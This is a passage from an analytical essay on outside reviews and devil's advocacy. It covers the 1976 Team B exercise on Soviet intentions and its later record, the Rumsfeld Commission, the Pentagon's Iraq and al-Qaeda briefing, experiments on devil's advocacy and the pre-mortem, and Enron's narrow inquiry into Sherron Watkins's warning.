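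Their questions probably explain much of the difference. Herbst told the meeting that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design alone, and that no data existed on the guidance systems of the two newest large missiles. An official analyst could agree with him about what was missing while disagreeing about the best guess. Both sides also knew how much the answer mattered, because Teller had explained to the board that, against a hardened missile silo, the disputed difference in accuracy was equivalent to making the warhead about eight times as powerful. Neither side had a similar way to settle whether Soviet leaders privately expected to win a nuclear war. A junior analyst is unlikely to win an argument with a general about Russian history, but can correct him on a technical point with the right test data.

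Pipes's own team provides some evidence for this. The Senate committee credited it with useful criticisms on certain technical intelligence questions but said the give-and-take was missing on the broader issues. The same members, chosen for the same opinions, did better when they argued about narrower questions.

Still, the three teams differed in their members, their questions and their opponents all at once, so nobody can say how much each factor mattered. The factors may also have made each other worse. Where evidence can settle a question, a one-sided team will sooner or later run into the evidence. On Soviet objectives there was little hard evidence to run into, so the members' prior opinions counted for more, and that was the team whose members had been picked for their opinions. *[sic]*

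### The Senate's judgement and the replies

In its February 1978 report, the committee approved of outside reviews in principle and wanted them to continue. But it complained that the sponsors had so structured the objectives team's membership "that the outcome of the exercise was predetermined", and had monitored that team too loosely. It also objected that the experiment had portrayed the agencies as doves when their analysts held a wide range of views. It recommended broadly representative panels under stricter supervision. The committee deliberately did not judge whether Team A or Team B had been right about the Soviet Union.

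Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already record dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than the CIA or the State Department did. He thought Team B had intimidated analysts who held more balanced views, though he named no analyst or judgement that had changed under pressure. His charge of advocacy has more support. The board had said for two years that the estimates were too complacent, then helped choose a team already known to agree. That closely fits the definition of advocacy, even if Galvin and Cherne were less committed to the conclusion than Teller and Foster.

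Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the selection was perfectly reasonable. He believed the main purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been so misleading, and that this required people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar review in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that had alarmed Americans a few years before. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative.

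Moynihan's comparison works because by 1962 everyone knew that the missile gap had been an error. A sponsor who knows that an estimate was wrong can sensibly ask its critics to explain how the error happened. In 1976 the agencies accepted that they had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s, but that did not show they were wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted, which was still in dispute. A team of sceptics could help explain the earlier underestimate, but the sponsors also got it to rule on the disputed question.

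Senator Malcolm Wallop attacked the committee's refusal to say who was right. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so nobody can compare the quality of two estimates while ignoring the truth. That is true of estimates, but readers have to judge a review's procedure separately, because they must decide how far to trust the review before they know the truth, and in December 1976 nobody could verify Soviet intentions. Wallop also asked whether "predetermined" meant that distinguished scholars had been dishonest. It need not, because if a sponsor appoints honest people who all share a view, they will probably report that view.

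### What a selected panel's verdict is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a reader should learn from such a report. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the true ones for Team B. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that Soviet objectives are more threatening than the official estimate allows. A panel of known pessimists would report "threatening" 95% of the time if that were true and 85% of the time if it were false. When the panel reports "threatening", the reader's new probability is

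(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 32%.

The reader has moved by two percentage points. Now suppose that a panel of mixed opinions would report "threatening" 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The same report from this panel gives

(0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 60%.

The mixed panel is more likely than the pessimists to miss a real threat, but its warning is much stronger evidence because it gives fewer false alarms. The mixed panel is 3.5 times as likely to warn of a threat when it is real as when it isn't, while the pessimists are about 1.1 times as likely.

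If a panel of pessimists reported that Soviet objectives were no worse than the estimate held, the reader's probability that they were worse would fall from 30% to 12.5%, slightly further than after the same report from the mixed panel. With these numbers, though, the pessimists would report this only 12% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 85% false-alarm rate, which Wallop would presumably have rejected. If Pipes and his colleagues raised false alarms only 40% of the time, their verdict would bring the reader's estimate to about 50%. But they agreed on a lawyer's brief at their first meeting, which suggests a higher rate. The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how the sponsors chose the panel. Someone who reads in the newspaper about a group of eminent outside experts, and assumes their views were mixed, will arrive at 60% when the evidence warrants 32%.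 The sentence about deliberate selection was therefore among the most useful in the report.

A panel's arguments can be worth reading apart from its verdict, because other people can check them without trusting the panel. The intelligence community's own staff checked Team B's arguments in a draft review of February 1977, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*. After going back through the estimates since 1960, the reviewers complained that Pipes's team had not documented its alternative view, and they rejected the suggestion that analysts had shaded their judgements to suit policy. But they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. The estimates' drafters had expected the Soviets to be satisfied with rough parity in missiles, although Soviet writings available at the time showed that Moscow had dropped the idea behind that expectation in the mid-1960s.

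They also tested the charge that the drafters had included comparisons of American and Soviet strength without doing the analysis. About half of these comparisons in several recent estimates had reasonable support. The 1975 judgement that most American bombers on alert would survive a submarine missile attack had no explicit support, while the judgement about the growing threat to American missile silos rested on proper calculations. The reviewers worked for the organisation that Team B had criticised, so their concessions to Team B deserve more weight than their complaints about it.

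A reader who checks a one-sided team's arguments one at a time may find each of them sound and forget that nobody was commissioned to argue the other side. *Recommendations of Team "B"*, by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, proposed that outsiders "play the adversary role" perhaps every second year, with reports that would go straight to the president and that no agency could revise. The team accepted that such outsiders would bring their own biases, but thought the benefit of freedom from bureaucratic pressure outweighed this.

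Bush tried another approach in January 1977, in an estimate of Soviet objectives. It presented both the argument that Soviet leaders considered a war-winning superiority practical and attainable and the argument that they had no realistic expectation of it, particularly in the next decade. Bush explained in his covering *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* that he wanted to help readers understand the dispute rather than to resolve it, and he did not make the agencies say which side they took. This was close to the pair of briefs Anderson had suggested in August 1975, and the agencies' own analysts could write both.

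## After 1976: Team B's record, its defenders and its imitators

In *Team B*, an essay for the magazine *Commentary*, Pipes (1986) complained that nobody who attacked his team had asked whether it was right. None of the press clippings in his large file took up the question. He pointed out that when a doctor diagnoses a fatal illness, people may doubt the doctor's judgement, but they do not accuse him of wishing the patient ill. The complaint was fair, and it was hard to answer in 1986 because the Soviet files were closed and Team B's own report was still secret.

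Historians have since seen a good deal of both, and two of them are scathing about Team B. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat who once worked on the estimates, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official who wrote *Killing Détente* (1998), went through the team's claims about weapons one by one and reached a similar verdict. Garthoff and Cahn are right about most of the weapons, but Team B's record on spending and Soviet thinking is more mixed.

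### Bombers, submarines and missiles

The Backfire was a new Soviet bomber, and Americans disagreed about whether it could reach the United States. If it could, it ought to count towards the limits being negotiated in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* said that a bomber was usually considered strategic if its range without refuelling was at least about 6,000 kilometres, but warned that this definition was somewhat deceptive.

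Most American agencies credited the Backfire with a combat radius of about 2,800 nautical miles, which is how far it could fly out and still get home. A new CIA study put the figure between 1,850 and 2,100. A Soviet general at the talks said 2,160, and a remark by the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to President Ford implied 1,600. Team B thought the dispute was becoming academic, because every Backfire the Americans had seen could refuel in the air, and two refuellings would give it a range of more than 7,000 miles. The team expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 by early 1984.

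Cahn put the actual number in 1984 at 235. The Soviets removed the aircraft's refuelling probes in connection with the arms talks, and in 1985 the Pentagon's own intelligence agency cut its estimate of the bomber's range. Team B's forecast was too high by a factor of two even though this was one of its more careful chapters. The chapter was right that the Soviets were turning a transport aircraft, the Il-76, into a tanker, and it fairly listed the evidence against Team B's view, including the small tanker fleet and the lack of practice in refuelling.

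The chapter on anti-submarine warfare was weaker. The 1975 estimate gave the Soviets little chance of finding and tracking American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. Team B objected that the Soviets were spending heavily on detection methods that did not rely on sound, which it said American analysts understood poorly. It found the absence of any deployed system "difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one that nobody had noticed. This reasoning treats the failure to find a system as evidence that it exists. No such system was ever found. The team's milder request for a neutral scientific review of the evidence was sensible.

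Missile accuracy mattered most, and the error about it came from one of the technical B Teams that the Senate committee had praised. Engineers measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. In 1974 the American agencies estimated this radius at about 470 metres for the newest Soviet missiles, which carried several independently aimed warheads. The technical team thought the missiles were more accurate, and estimates after 1976 generally assumed about 400 metres.

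Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked these numbers against the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Soviet Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. Kataev's figures for the same missiles were 650 to 700 metres. The agencies had already overrated the missiles, and they overrated them more after the B Team's challenge. Competitive analysis can evidently be civil, expert and constructive and still make an estimate worse, at least when neither side has the data to settle the question.

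The next generation shows how much such errors matter. The chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo is roughly

p = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²),

where R is the distance at which the explosion would still wreck the silo and C is the circular error probable. American intelligence credited the upgraded missiles of the late 1970s with an accuracy of 220 to 280 metres, while Kataev's papers give 350 to 430. Take the midpoints, 250 and 390 metres, and suppose for illustration that R is 250 metres. On the American figure each warhead has a 50% chance, and two warheads aimed at the same silo have a 75% chance, which is the low end of what a 1981 estimate claimed for a Soviet attack. On the Soviet figure each warhead has about a 25% chance and a pair about 43%. Of the 1,000 American silos, roughly 570 would survive instead of 250.

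This calculation leaves out warheads that fail to arrive or explode. The Soviet test flights were also shorter than a flight to America, so even Kataev's figures may overstate how well the missiles would have performed. Podvig made a fuller calculation from the missiles deployed in each year. He found that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had said it possessed a decade earlier.

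Team B accused the agencies of consistently underestimating the Soviets, and it had a strong case for the 1960s. In their 1964 estimate, the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviets wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles, a number the Soviets soon passed. But by 1974 the agencies were overestimating. That year they projected that the Soviets would have from about 7,000 warheads on such missiles by the mid-1980s, in the low projection, to as many as 14,000, in the high one. Soviet planners intended to level off at 6,200 to 6,500. In 1981 and 1982, after absorbing Team B's criticisms, the agencies forecast about 10,000 by 1988.

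The team did better on shorter-range weapons. It complained that the main estimate had stopped covering these weapons in 1970, just before the Soviets began a major build-up of them. It singled out the SS-20, a mobile missile that could strike Europe and China. The build-up was real, and according to *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, the intelligence agencies' estimate for 1984–85, the Soviets started building more SS-20 bases in 1984 than in any earlier year.

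### Money

The official estimates of Soviet military spending had been badly wrong. Until 1975 the agencies put defence at 6 to 8% of Soviet national product, hardly more than the American share. In 1976 they raised their estimate to 11–13%, partly because of a source who had examined the Soviet budget for 1970. Team B did not discover the error, but emphasised it heavily. It argued that the armed forces had an almost absolute first claim on a "large and expanding" national product, and that civilian needs were unlikely to hold back strategic weapons in the foreseeable future.

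The correction did not support that argument. The CIA had found that Soviet industry spent about twice as much as previously estimated to make the missiles and tanks already counted, not that there were twice as many of them. An economy that pays double for its weapons is under greater strain. The CIA estimated that Soviet economic growth slowed from about 5% a year in the late 1960s to about 2% around 1980. In 1983 the agency told Congress that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976, the year of Team B's forecast. For much of that period it had reported steady growth, so the official estimates had been too high as well.

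Podvig adds that the cost of converting old silos was apparently the main limit on how many of the new missiles the Soviets deployed. But in 1990 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said that the military took 18% of national income. Team B was right that the Soviet Union put its armed forces ahead of consumers and wrong to infer that this priority had no limit.

### Did Soviet leaders expect to win a nuclear war?

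Pipes cared most about this question, and his defence is strongest here. In 1986 he blamed the mirror-imaging in the estimates on American scientists and their doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because the other could still devastate it in return. He argued that Soviet scientists had politely encouraged them at conferences to think that Moscow accepted the doctrine too. But Soviet officers wrote in their own military journals about striking first and winning. The Soviet Union also had civil defence, air defence and an anti-missile system around Moscow, which made little sense for a government content to remain vulnerable to attack. It also kept building missiles after drawing level with the United States in about 1969.

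This was a good criticism of American analysts. The staff reviewers who upheld it in 1977 added, in the draft the CIA later released, that too few specialists had time to read Soviet military writing in depth, and that the papers on Soviet policy were descriptive essays with little rigorous analysis. Howard Stoertz, who ran the official estimate in 1976, wrote to *Commentary* that later estimates paid more attention to Soviet doctrine and that the B Teams deserved some of the credit. Pipes still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy said in the introduction to its 2025 reprint that mirror-imaging and similar habits continue to distort American assessments of adversaries. That may well be true, but the introduction does not discuss what the Soviet files showed about Team B's alternative.

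Those files suggest the opposite. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet officials fought so bitterly over nuclear strategy that they called the dispute the "small civil war". They chose to pay for missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate, rather than keep their cheap, vulnerable ones, which would be useful only if the Soviet Union struck first. According to Podvig, stronger silos, radiation-resistant electronics, mobile launchers, early-warning radars, and command systems that could still send orders under attack followed. The Soviets also developed a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, but they did not deploy it. A government planning to destroy American silos would almost certainly have deployed it.

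Both sides were often interpreting the same hardened structures. Team B counted more than 700 hardened command posts and other facilities and called them clear evidence of a wish to fight a nuclear war. But a country that intends only to retaliate also needs command posts that survive the first attack, so analysts could not infer Soviet intentions from how hard the structures were. American intelligence also overestimated the hardness of the missile silos, judging that they could withstand blasts of 5,000 pounds per square inch and sometimes far more. The strongest could withstand about 1,500, and in 1979 some 40% of the silos could withstand no more than 150.

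Pipes opened his 1986 essay with a remark by Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved to be impeached. Pipes approved because he thought such preparations made American deterrence more credible. He did not interpret similar statements by Soviet officers this way, although general staffs routinely prepare to prevail, and doing so shows little about whether their governments want a war or expect to win one.

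His reply to Stoertz has a related problem. Stoertz suggested that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on the claim that Moscow thought it could win. Pipes answered that Soviet writers had toned down their boasts largely because they had learned from the publicity about Team B that the boasts were doing harm. He may have been right, but if he could count both boasts and their absence as evidence of the same intention, nothing a Soviet author printed could have counted against him.

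The later evidence has gaps too. Kataev's papers come from one official and deal mostly with missile programmes. Interviews with senior Soviet officers in the early 1990s supported Podvig's reading, but those men were talking to Americans after their own side had lost. Neither source shows what the leadership would have done in a crisis. Podvig thinks that momentum in the arms industry, and the lack of anyone able to restrain it, drove the build-up far more than any plan to win. He does not claim that the Soviet programmes were benign.

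### What the report changed

By Pipes's own account, Team B mostly stated openly what many specialists already thought. Albert Wohlstetter, a leading nuclear strategist, had published evidence in 1974 that the agencies habitually underestimated Soviet forces. The CIA had already corrected its estimates of Soviet military spending. The US Air Force had been working on a large new missile, the MX, since the early 1970s. The Committee on the Present Danger, the private group that did most to turn these worries into a political campaign, was founded in the summer of 1976, when Pipes's team had barely begun.

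The leaks drew public attention to the campaign. The Committee announced its formation after the November election, and newspapers reported on Team B a few weeks later. Paul Nitze belonged to both groups. Pipes joined the Committee's executive board early in 1977 and wrote two of its policy statements, one of them against the new arms treaty, SALT II. In July he published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War", which made much of the team's argument public while the report stayed classified, so readers could not check the argument against the report.

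Pipes also claimed that his team had forced a drastic revision of the 1976 estimate. Stoertz denied it, and said the official view had been growing more pessimistic for years as evidence of the Soviet build-up accumulated. The staff reviewers of 1977 had likewise found that the view changed slowly, in response to the evidence. Yet the estimate issued in February 1978 stated flatly that the Soviets rejected American notions of strategic stability. Most likely, Team B pushed the agencies further in a direction they were already moving.

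The most consequential part of Team B's report may have been the date it gave for a relatively short-term threat, which it thought might crest "in 1980 to 1983". By the end of the decade this had grown into the "window of vulnerability", the argument that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy about 90% of America's land-based missiles with only 210 of their own 1,400. In this scenario, the president would still have submarines and bombers, but these could not reliably destroy Soviet silos, so he could only strike cities. If he did, the Soviets would use their remaining missiles on American cities. He would therefore not retaliate at all, and Moscow, knowing this, could bully the United States until new American missiles arrived in the mid-1980s.

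Each step depends on the one before, and the accuracy figures show that the first was false. The last steps were doubtful even at the time. By the American agencies' count, the surviving submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70% of the value of the Soviet economy, and no Soviet leader could have been sure that the president would hold back these forces. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, judged a disarming attack virtually impossible and recommended putting the MX missile in the silos that were supposed to be vulnerable.

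By then the idea had already had its political effect. Reagan, a member of the Committee, gave nearly thirty fellow members senior posts within weeks of taking office. Pipes joined the staff of the National Security Council. It is less clear how much Team B contributed to Reagan's military build-up. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more to prevent ratification of SALT II than any report, and President Carter had begun to raise defence spending and revise nuclear strategy before he lost the election. Team B gave the Committee's campaign the authority of a secret official review, but the campaign would have existed in a weaker form without it.

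### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995 the intelligence agencies judged that for the next fifteen years no country beyond the established nuclear powers would build or acquire a missile able to reach the mainland United States. Republicans in Congress suspected that the judgement had been shaped to suit a Democratic president who did not want to build a missile defence. In 1996 a panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, found no political slant but criticised the quality of the work. Congress had meanwhile created the commission that Donald Rumsfeld later chaired.

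The Rumsfeld Commission looked like a remedy for Team B's defects. The law that created it gave the leaders of both parties a say in choosing its nine members. Paul Wolfowitz, who had advised Team B, served alongside Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence, and Lee Butler, a retired general who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. In July 1998 they reported unanimously that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that the United States might get little or no warning. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. American intelligence had not known about the third stage, which failed.

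The commissioners disagreed about so much else that their agreement is far better evidence than agreement among Pipes's colleagues. But they agreed only on what hostile states could do after deciding to build long-range missiles, and gave no probability that those states would decide to. North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, nineteen years after the report, and Iran had not tested one by 2023. Neither fact refutes the commission, because outsiders can't tell when, or whether, either country made the decision that would start the five-year period.

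Garwin stood by the findings but objected to what politicians did with them. Within two weeks he wrote in the *New York Times* that he was alarmed that people were treating the report as support for a national missile defence. The commission had assessed the threat but not endorsed a remedy. He thought the proposed system would fail against simple countermeasures, and that an enemy could more easily fire short-range missiles from ships. In 1999 Congress nevertheless made it national policy to deploy such a defence as soon as the technology allowed. The commission's varied membership had protected its reasoning, but Garwin still could not control how supporters of missile defence used the report he had signed.

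### The Pentagon's briefing on Iraq and al-Qaeda

By 2002 Rumsfeld was secretary of defense and Wolfowitz was his deputy. Both distrusted the CIA's view that Iraq and al-Qaeda had no close working relationship. At Wolfowitz's request, a few staff members in the office of Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, reviewed the intelligence. Their briefing described the relationship as mature and symbiotic. It listed a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and the leader of the September 11 hijackers as a known contact, though the CIA doubted the meeting had taken place.

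In August the staff briefed George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and in September they briefed senior White House officials. The White House briefing included a slide on fundamental problems with how the agencies were assessing the information. The staff had left that slide out of Tenet's briefing, so the man responsible for the analysis did not see the main criticism of it.

The Defense Department's inspector general reported in February 2007 that Feith's office had given decision-makers alternative intelligence assessments without making clear that some of them contradicted the intelligence agencies' consensus. He called this inappropriate, but not illegal or unauthorised. Feith replied that his staff had criticised intelligence rather than produced it, and that policy officials have a duty to question what the CIA tells them. The policy office made a similar case in its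 formal response and added that the deputy secretary had ordered the work.

Their reply has some merit. Officials would soon stop challenging a consensus if the government punished them for it, and the agencies were badly wrong about Iraqi weapons that same year. But the reply is a weak answer to the inspector general's complaint, which was about labelling. Readers cannot weigh a dissent unless they know that it is a dissent and how the other side answers it. On the substance, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported in 2004 that it had found contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda but no evidence of a collaborative operational relationship.

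Wolfowitz and Rumsfeld had already made up their minds about the CIA's analysis when they asked their own subordinates for a second opinion, so this was a plainer case of advocacy than Team B. The 1976 rules had at least required Pipes's team to show its draft to the analysts it accused and defend it in front of them.

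## 1972–2009: devil's advocates in companies and in experiments

Companies appoint devil's advocates too, often on the advice of psychologists. In 1972 the Yale psychologist Irving Janis published *Victims of Groupthink*, a book about American foreign policy disasters such as the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He blamed them on groupthink, his word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want to agree so much that they stop judging their options realistically. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the argument, Janis proposed nine remedies that he expected to be useful in business as well as government. The sixth was that at every general meeting to weigh policy options, at least one member should play devil's advocate and challenge the majority's case as a good lawyer would. He also proposed that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at the start, and that the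 group hold a "second-chance" meeting before its final decision.

Janis took many of these remedies from two successes, the Marshall Plan and President Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis. Two cases are too few to tell which of the nine remedies mattered, or whether the devil's advocate did. His diagnosis, groupthink, has also found little support. Ramon Aldag, a management scholar, wrote with Sally Fuller in 1998 that a quarter of a century had gone by "virtually devoid of support for the phenomenon". The remedies could still work even if the diagnosis is wrong, but they would need separate evidence.

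### George Ball's licensed dissent

James Thomson had already warned about this remedy in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He drew on his five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House to explain how able people had led the country into the Vietnam War. One of his explanations was "the domestication of dissenters", and his main example was George Ball, the under secretary of state.

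Ball really did oppose the war. In 1961 he told Kennedy that sending troops would put 300,000 men in the paddies and jungles within five years. Kennedy told him he was crazy, according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007). American troop numbers passed 300,000 in 1966.

Under President Johnson, Ball's colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. As the war grew, they asked him from time to time to give his views. Thomson supposed that this made everyone feel good, Ball because he had fought for what was right and the others because they had given the case against the war a full hearing. On 1 July 1965 Ball warned Johnson again in a memo that Time's *Pentagon Papers* later called prescient. Later that month Johnson announced that he was sending 50,000 more troops.

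Thomson was guessing at other men's feelings, and he acknowledged that things might have got worse faster without Ball. Ball also held back at times. According to American Diplomacy, the 1961 warnings were the extent of his dissent in the Kennedy years. Thomson thought many officials held back to save their influence for a later fight. His account suggests, but can't prove, that nothing Ball said could have changed Johnson's mind, and that the hearings were therefore only for show.

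Janis cited Thomson on how Johnson's circle tamed its doubters, and gave the example of Bill Moyers, an aide whom the president greeted at meetings as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". He still recommended devil's advocates, but his first remedy was for the leader to ask every member to be a critical evaluator. He said the leader had to reinforce this by accepting criticism of his own judgement. A devil's advocate is probably worth little to a leader who won't accept such criticism.

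### Structured debate in the laboratory

Management researchers began to test the idea in experiments. In the best known, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave a business case to small groups of students and assigned each group one of three procedures. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members drew up a plan and the other half attacked it, then they revised it together. In dialectical inquiry, the second half also produced a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debated both plans. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

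Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at exposing hidden assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision. That matters in a company because the managers who argue about a plan also have to carry it out.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, examined why debate helped by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. The groups that debated did significantly better than their average member, but the consensus groups did not. Seeking consensus can apparently waste the knowledge of a group's best members.

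Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a single recommendation that nobody challenges. His results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. A later paper by Valacich and Schwenk, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarized past research as showing that both techniques improve on the expert approach.

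Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result. The groups that used it took longer to finish their plans, however. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) used a business game and favoured dialectical inquiry, which its participants also liked best, again contrary to earlier work. Collins's teaching text, *Improving deliberation*, calls the research on devil's advocates mixed. The claim that some organised challenge is better than none has more support than any ranking of the methods.

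Experiments with students probably make devil's advocates look more effective than they would be on a board of directors. The students had no chief executive who had already announced the plan, and nobody's promotion depended on pleasing him. They all read the same case, whereas directors learn most of what they know from the managers whose proposal they are judging. The experimenters scored how good the recommendations looked, because nobody was going to carry them out.

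*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers and again found that debate led to better decisions. The 1991 business game also included experienced managers. Using managers answers the objection that students know too little about business, but not the objection about power, since a manager in an experiment can attack a plan without attacking his boss.

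The procedure may explain some of the benefit, because the group in the 1986 experiment had to rework its plan after the attack. Johnson's advisers could listen politely and carry on. A board that hears its devil's advocate for ten minutes before voting is more like Johnson's advisers than like the students.

### Assigned and authentic dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an extract from one of her books, describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant read arguments she believed came from others in her group, but the researchers had written them all in advance. On the first ballot she learned that two others shared her preference for a low award.

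The researchers then varied the position of one member, person B, and the reason for it. In one condition B also wanted a low award. In another B sincerely wanted a high one, and in a third B argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere B and the assigned B used exactly the same words, so any difference in how people reacted came from what they believed about B. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted these thoughts and separated each participant's own ideas from paraphrases of what others had written.

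The devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. A company that uses one therefore risks making its board more attached to its plan.

In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to agree with it. They counted the solutions people came up with and rated their quality. The authentic dissenter did better than all three.

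The third kind is the most interesting because it resembles George Ball's case. This devil's advocate believed every word, and the others knew it, but the assignment still weakened the effect. An organisation that gives a real dissenter the official job of dissenting may lose part of what made him useful. The standing offices described earlier give that job to everyone they hire.

Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. She also says that a majority's power comes from unanimity, so even a mistaken challenger frees others to speak. An assigned advocate might have some of the same effect if quiet doubters join in. Nemeth's participants had little chance to do so because every other voice in the group was scripted.

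Her results are consistent with the earlier experiments. Schweiger and his colleagues showed that an assigned critic can be better than no critic, and Nemeth showed that an assigned critic is worse than an authentic dissenter. Her evidence is narrower, though. It comes from one research group and concerns what people think of after a single short exchange, which differs from what a company does after months of argument. A company also can't appoint an authentic dissenter when everybody agrees. It can hire people who are likely to disagree and avoid punishing them when they do, but both are slower and more expensive than assigning someone the role at the start of a meeting.

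### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem lets everyone in a group criticise a plan without making anyone the official critic. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, thought that many projects fail because people keep their reservations to themselves during planning. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), he told teams to assume that the project they were planning had just failed and to suggest plausible reasons why. When everyone has been asked to explain a failure, pointing out a flaw contributes to the exercise and no longer looks disloyal.

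Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington and wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. To justify the word "correctly", researchers would have to wait for the outcome and establish what caused it, which is much harder than counting the reasons people offer.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the pre-mortem more directly. Collins reports in *The premortem* that 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

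Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. A good plan would presumably lose some support in a pre-mortem too, and the students' plan was never tested in a real epidemic, which could have shown whose confidence was right. The inventor of the method also helped to run the test. Still, a pre-mortem takes little time, and it avoids the trouble Nemeth found with assigned dissenters, because nobody has to defend a position they don't hold. It does nothing about a leader who has already made up his mind. By 2019 Klein and two co-authors were writing about the misuse of pre-mortems on Wall Street.

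### Enron asks its own lawyers

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an accountant at the Houston energy company Enron, sent its chairman, Kenneth Lay, an anonymous one-page letter. She wrote that she was "incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals" and singled out a group of deals called the Raptors. Enron used them to make it appear that an outside party had agreed to cover losses on its investments. Only Enron had a substantial economic stake in the supposed outsider, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed LJM2, the partnership behind the Raptors.

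*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's board ordered as the company collapsed, gives the fullest account of what Lay did next. Lay found the letter thoughtful and alarming, and passed it to James Derrick, the general counsel. They agreed that an outside law firm should investigate. Derrick thought Vinson & Elkins was the logical choice because it already knew Enron and the partnerships and could therefore work quickly. It knew them from working on the Raptors and other LJM deals, which both men recognised as a drawback. Watkins, who soon identified herself and met Lay for an hour, pointed this out too. According to a statement at a later hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, she had urged Enron to keep both Vinson & Elkins and its auditors, Arthur Andersen, out of the review.

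The firm gave the job to two partners, one of whom managed its relationship with Enron. They agreed with Derrick on limits to the review. Their final letter, reprinted in Baird and Picker's *Understanding Enron's Transactions II* (2002), excludes "the second guessing of the accounting advice and treatment" that Andersen had provided. The lawyers also would not analyse each transaction in detail, and would only decide whether Watkins had raised new facts that called for a wider investigation.

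The lawyers who received Watkins's complaint about Enron's accounting had agreed not to question that accounting. The condition about new facts made things worse, because Watkins had worked for Fastow for only a couple of months that summer and admitted that two of her most serious allegations rested on rumour. One was that Enron had secretly promised Fastow's partnership it would never lose money. Only an investigation with access to the books could have established whether the rumours were true, but she had to produce new facts to justify such an investigation.

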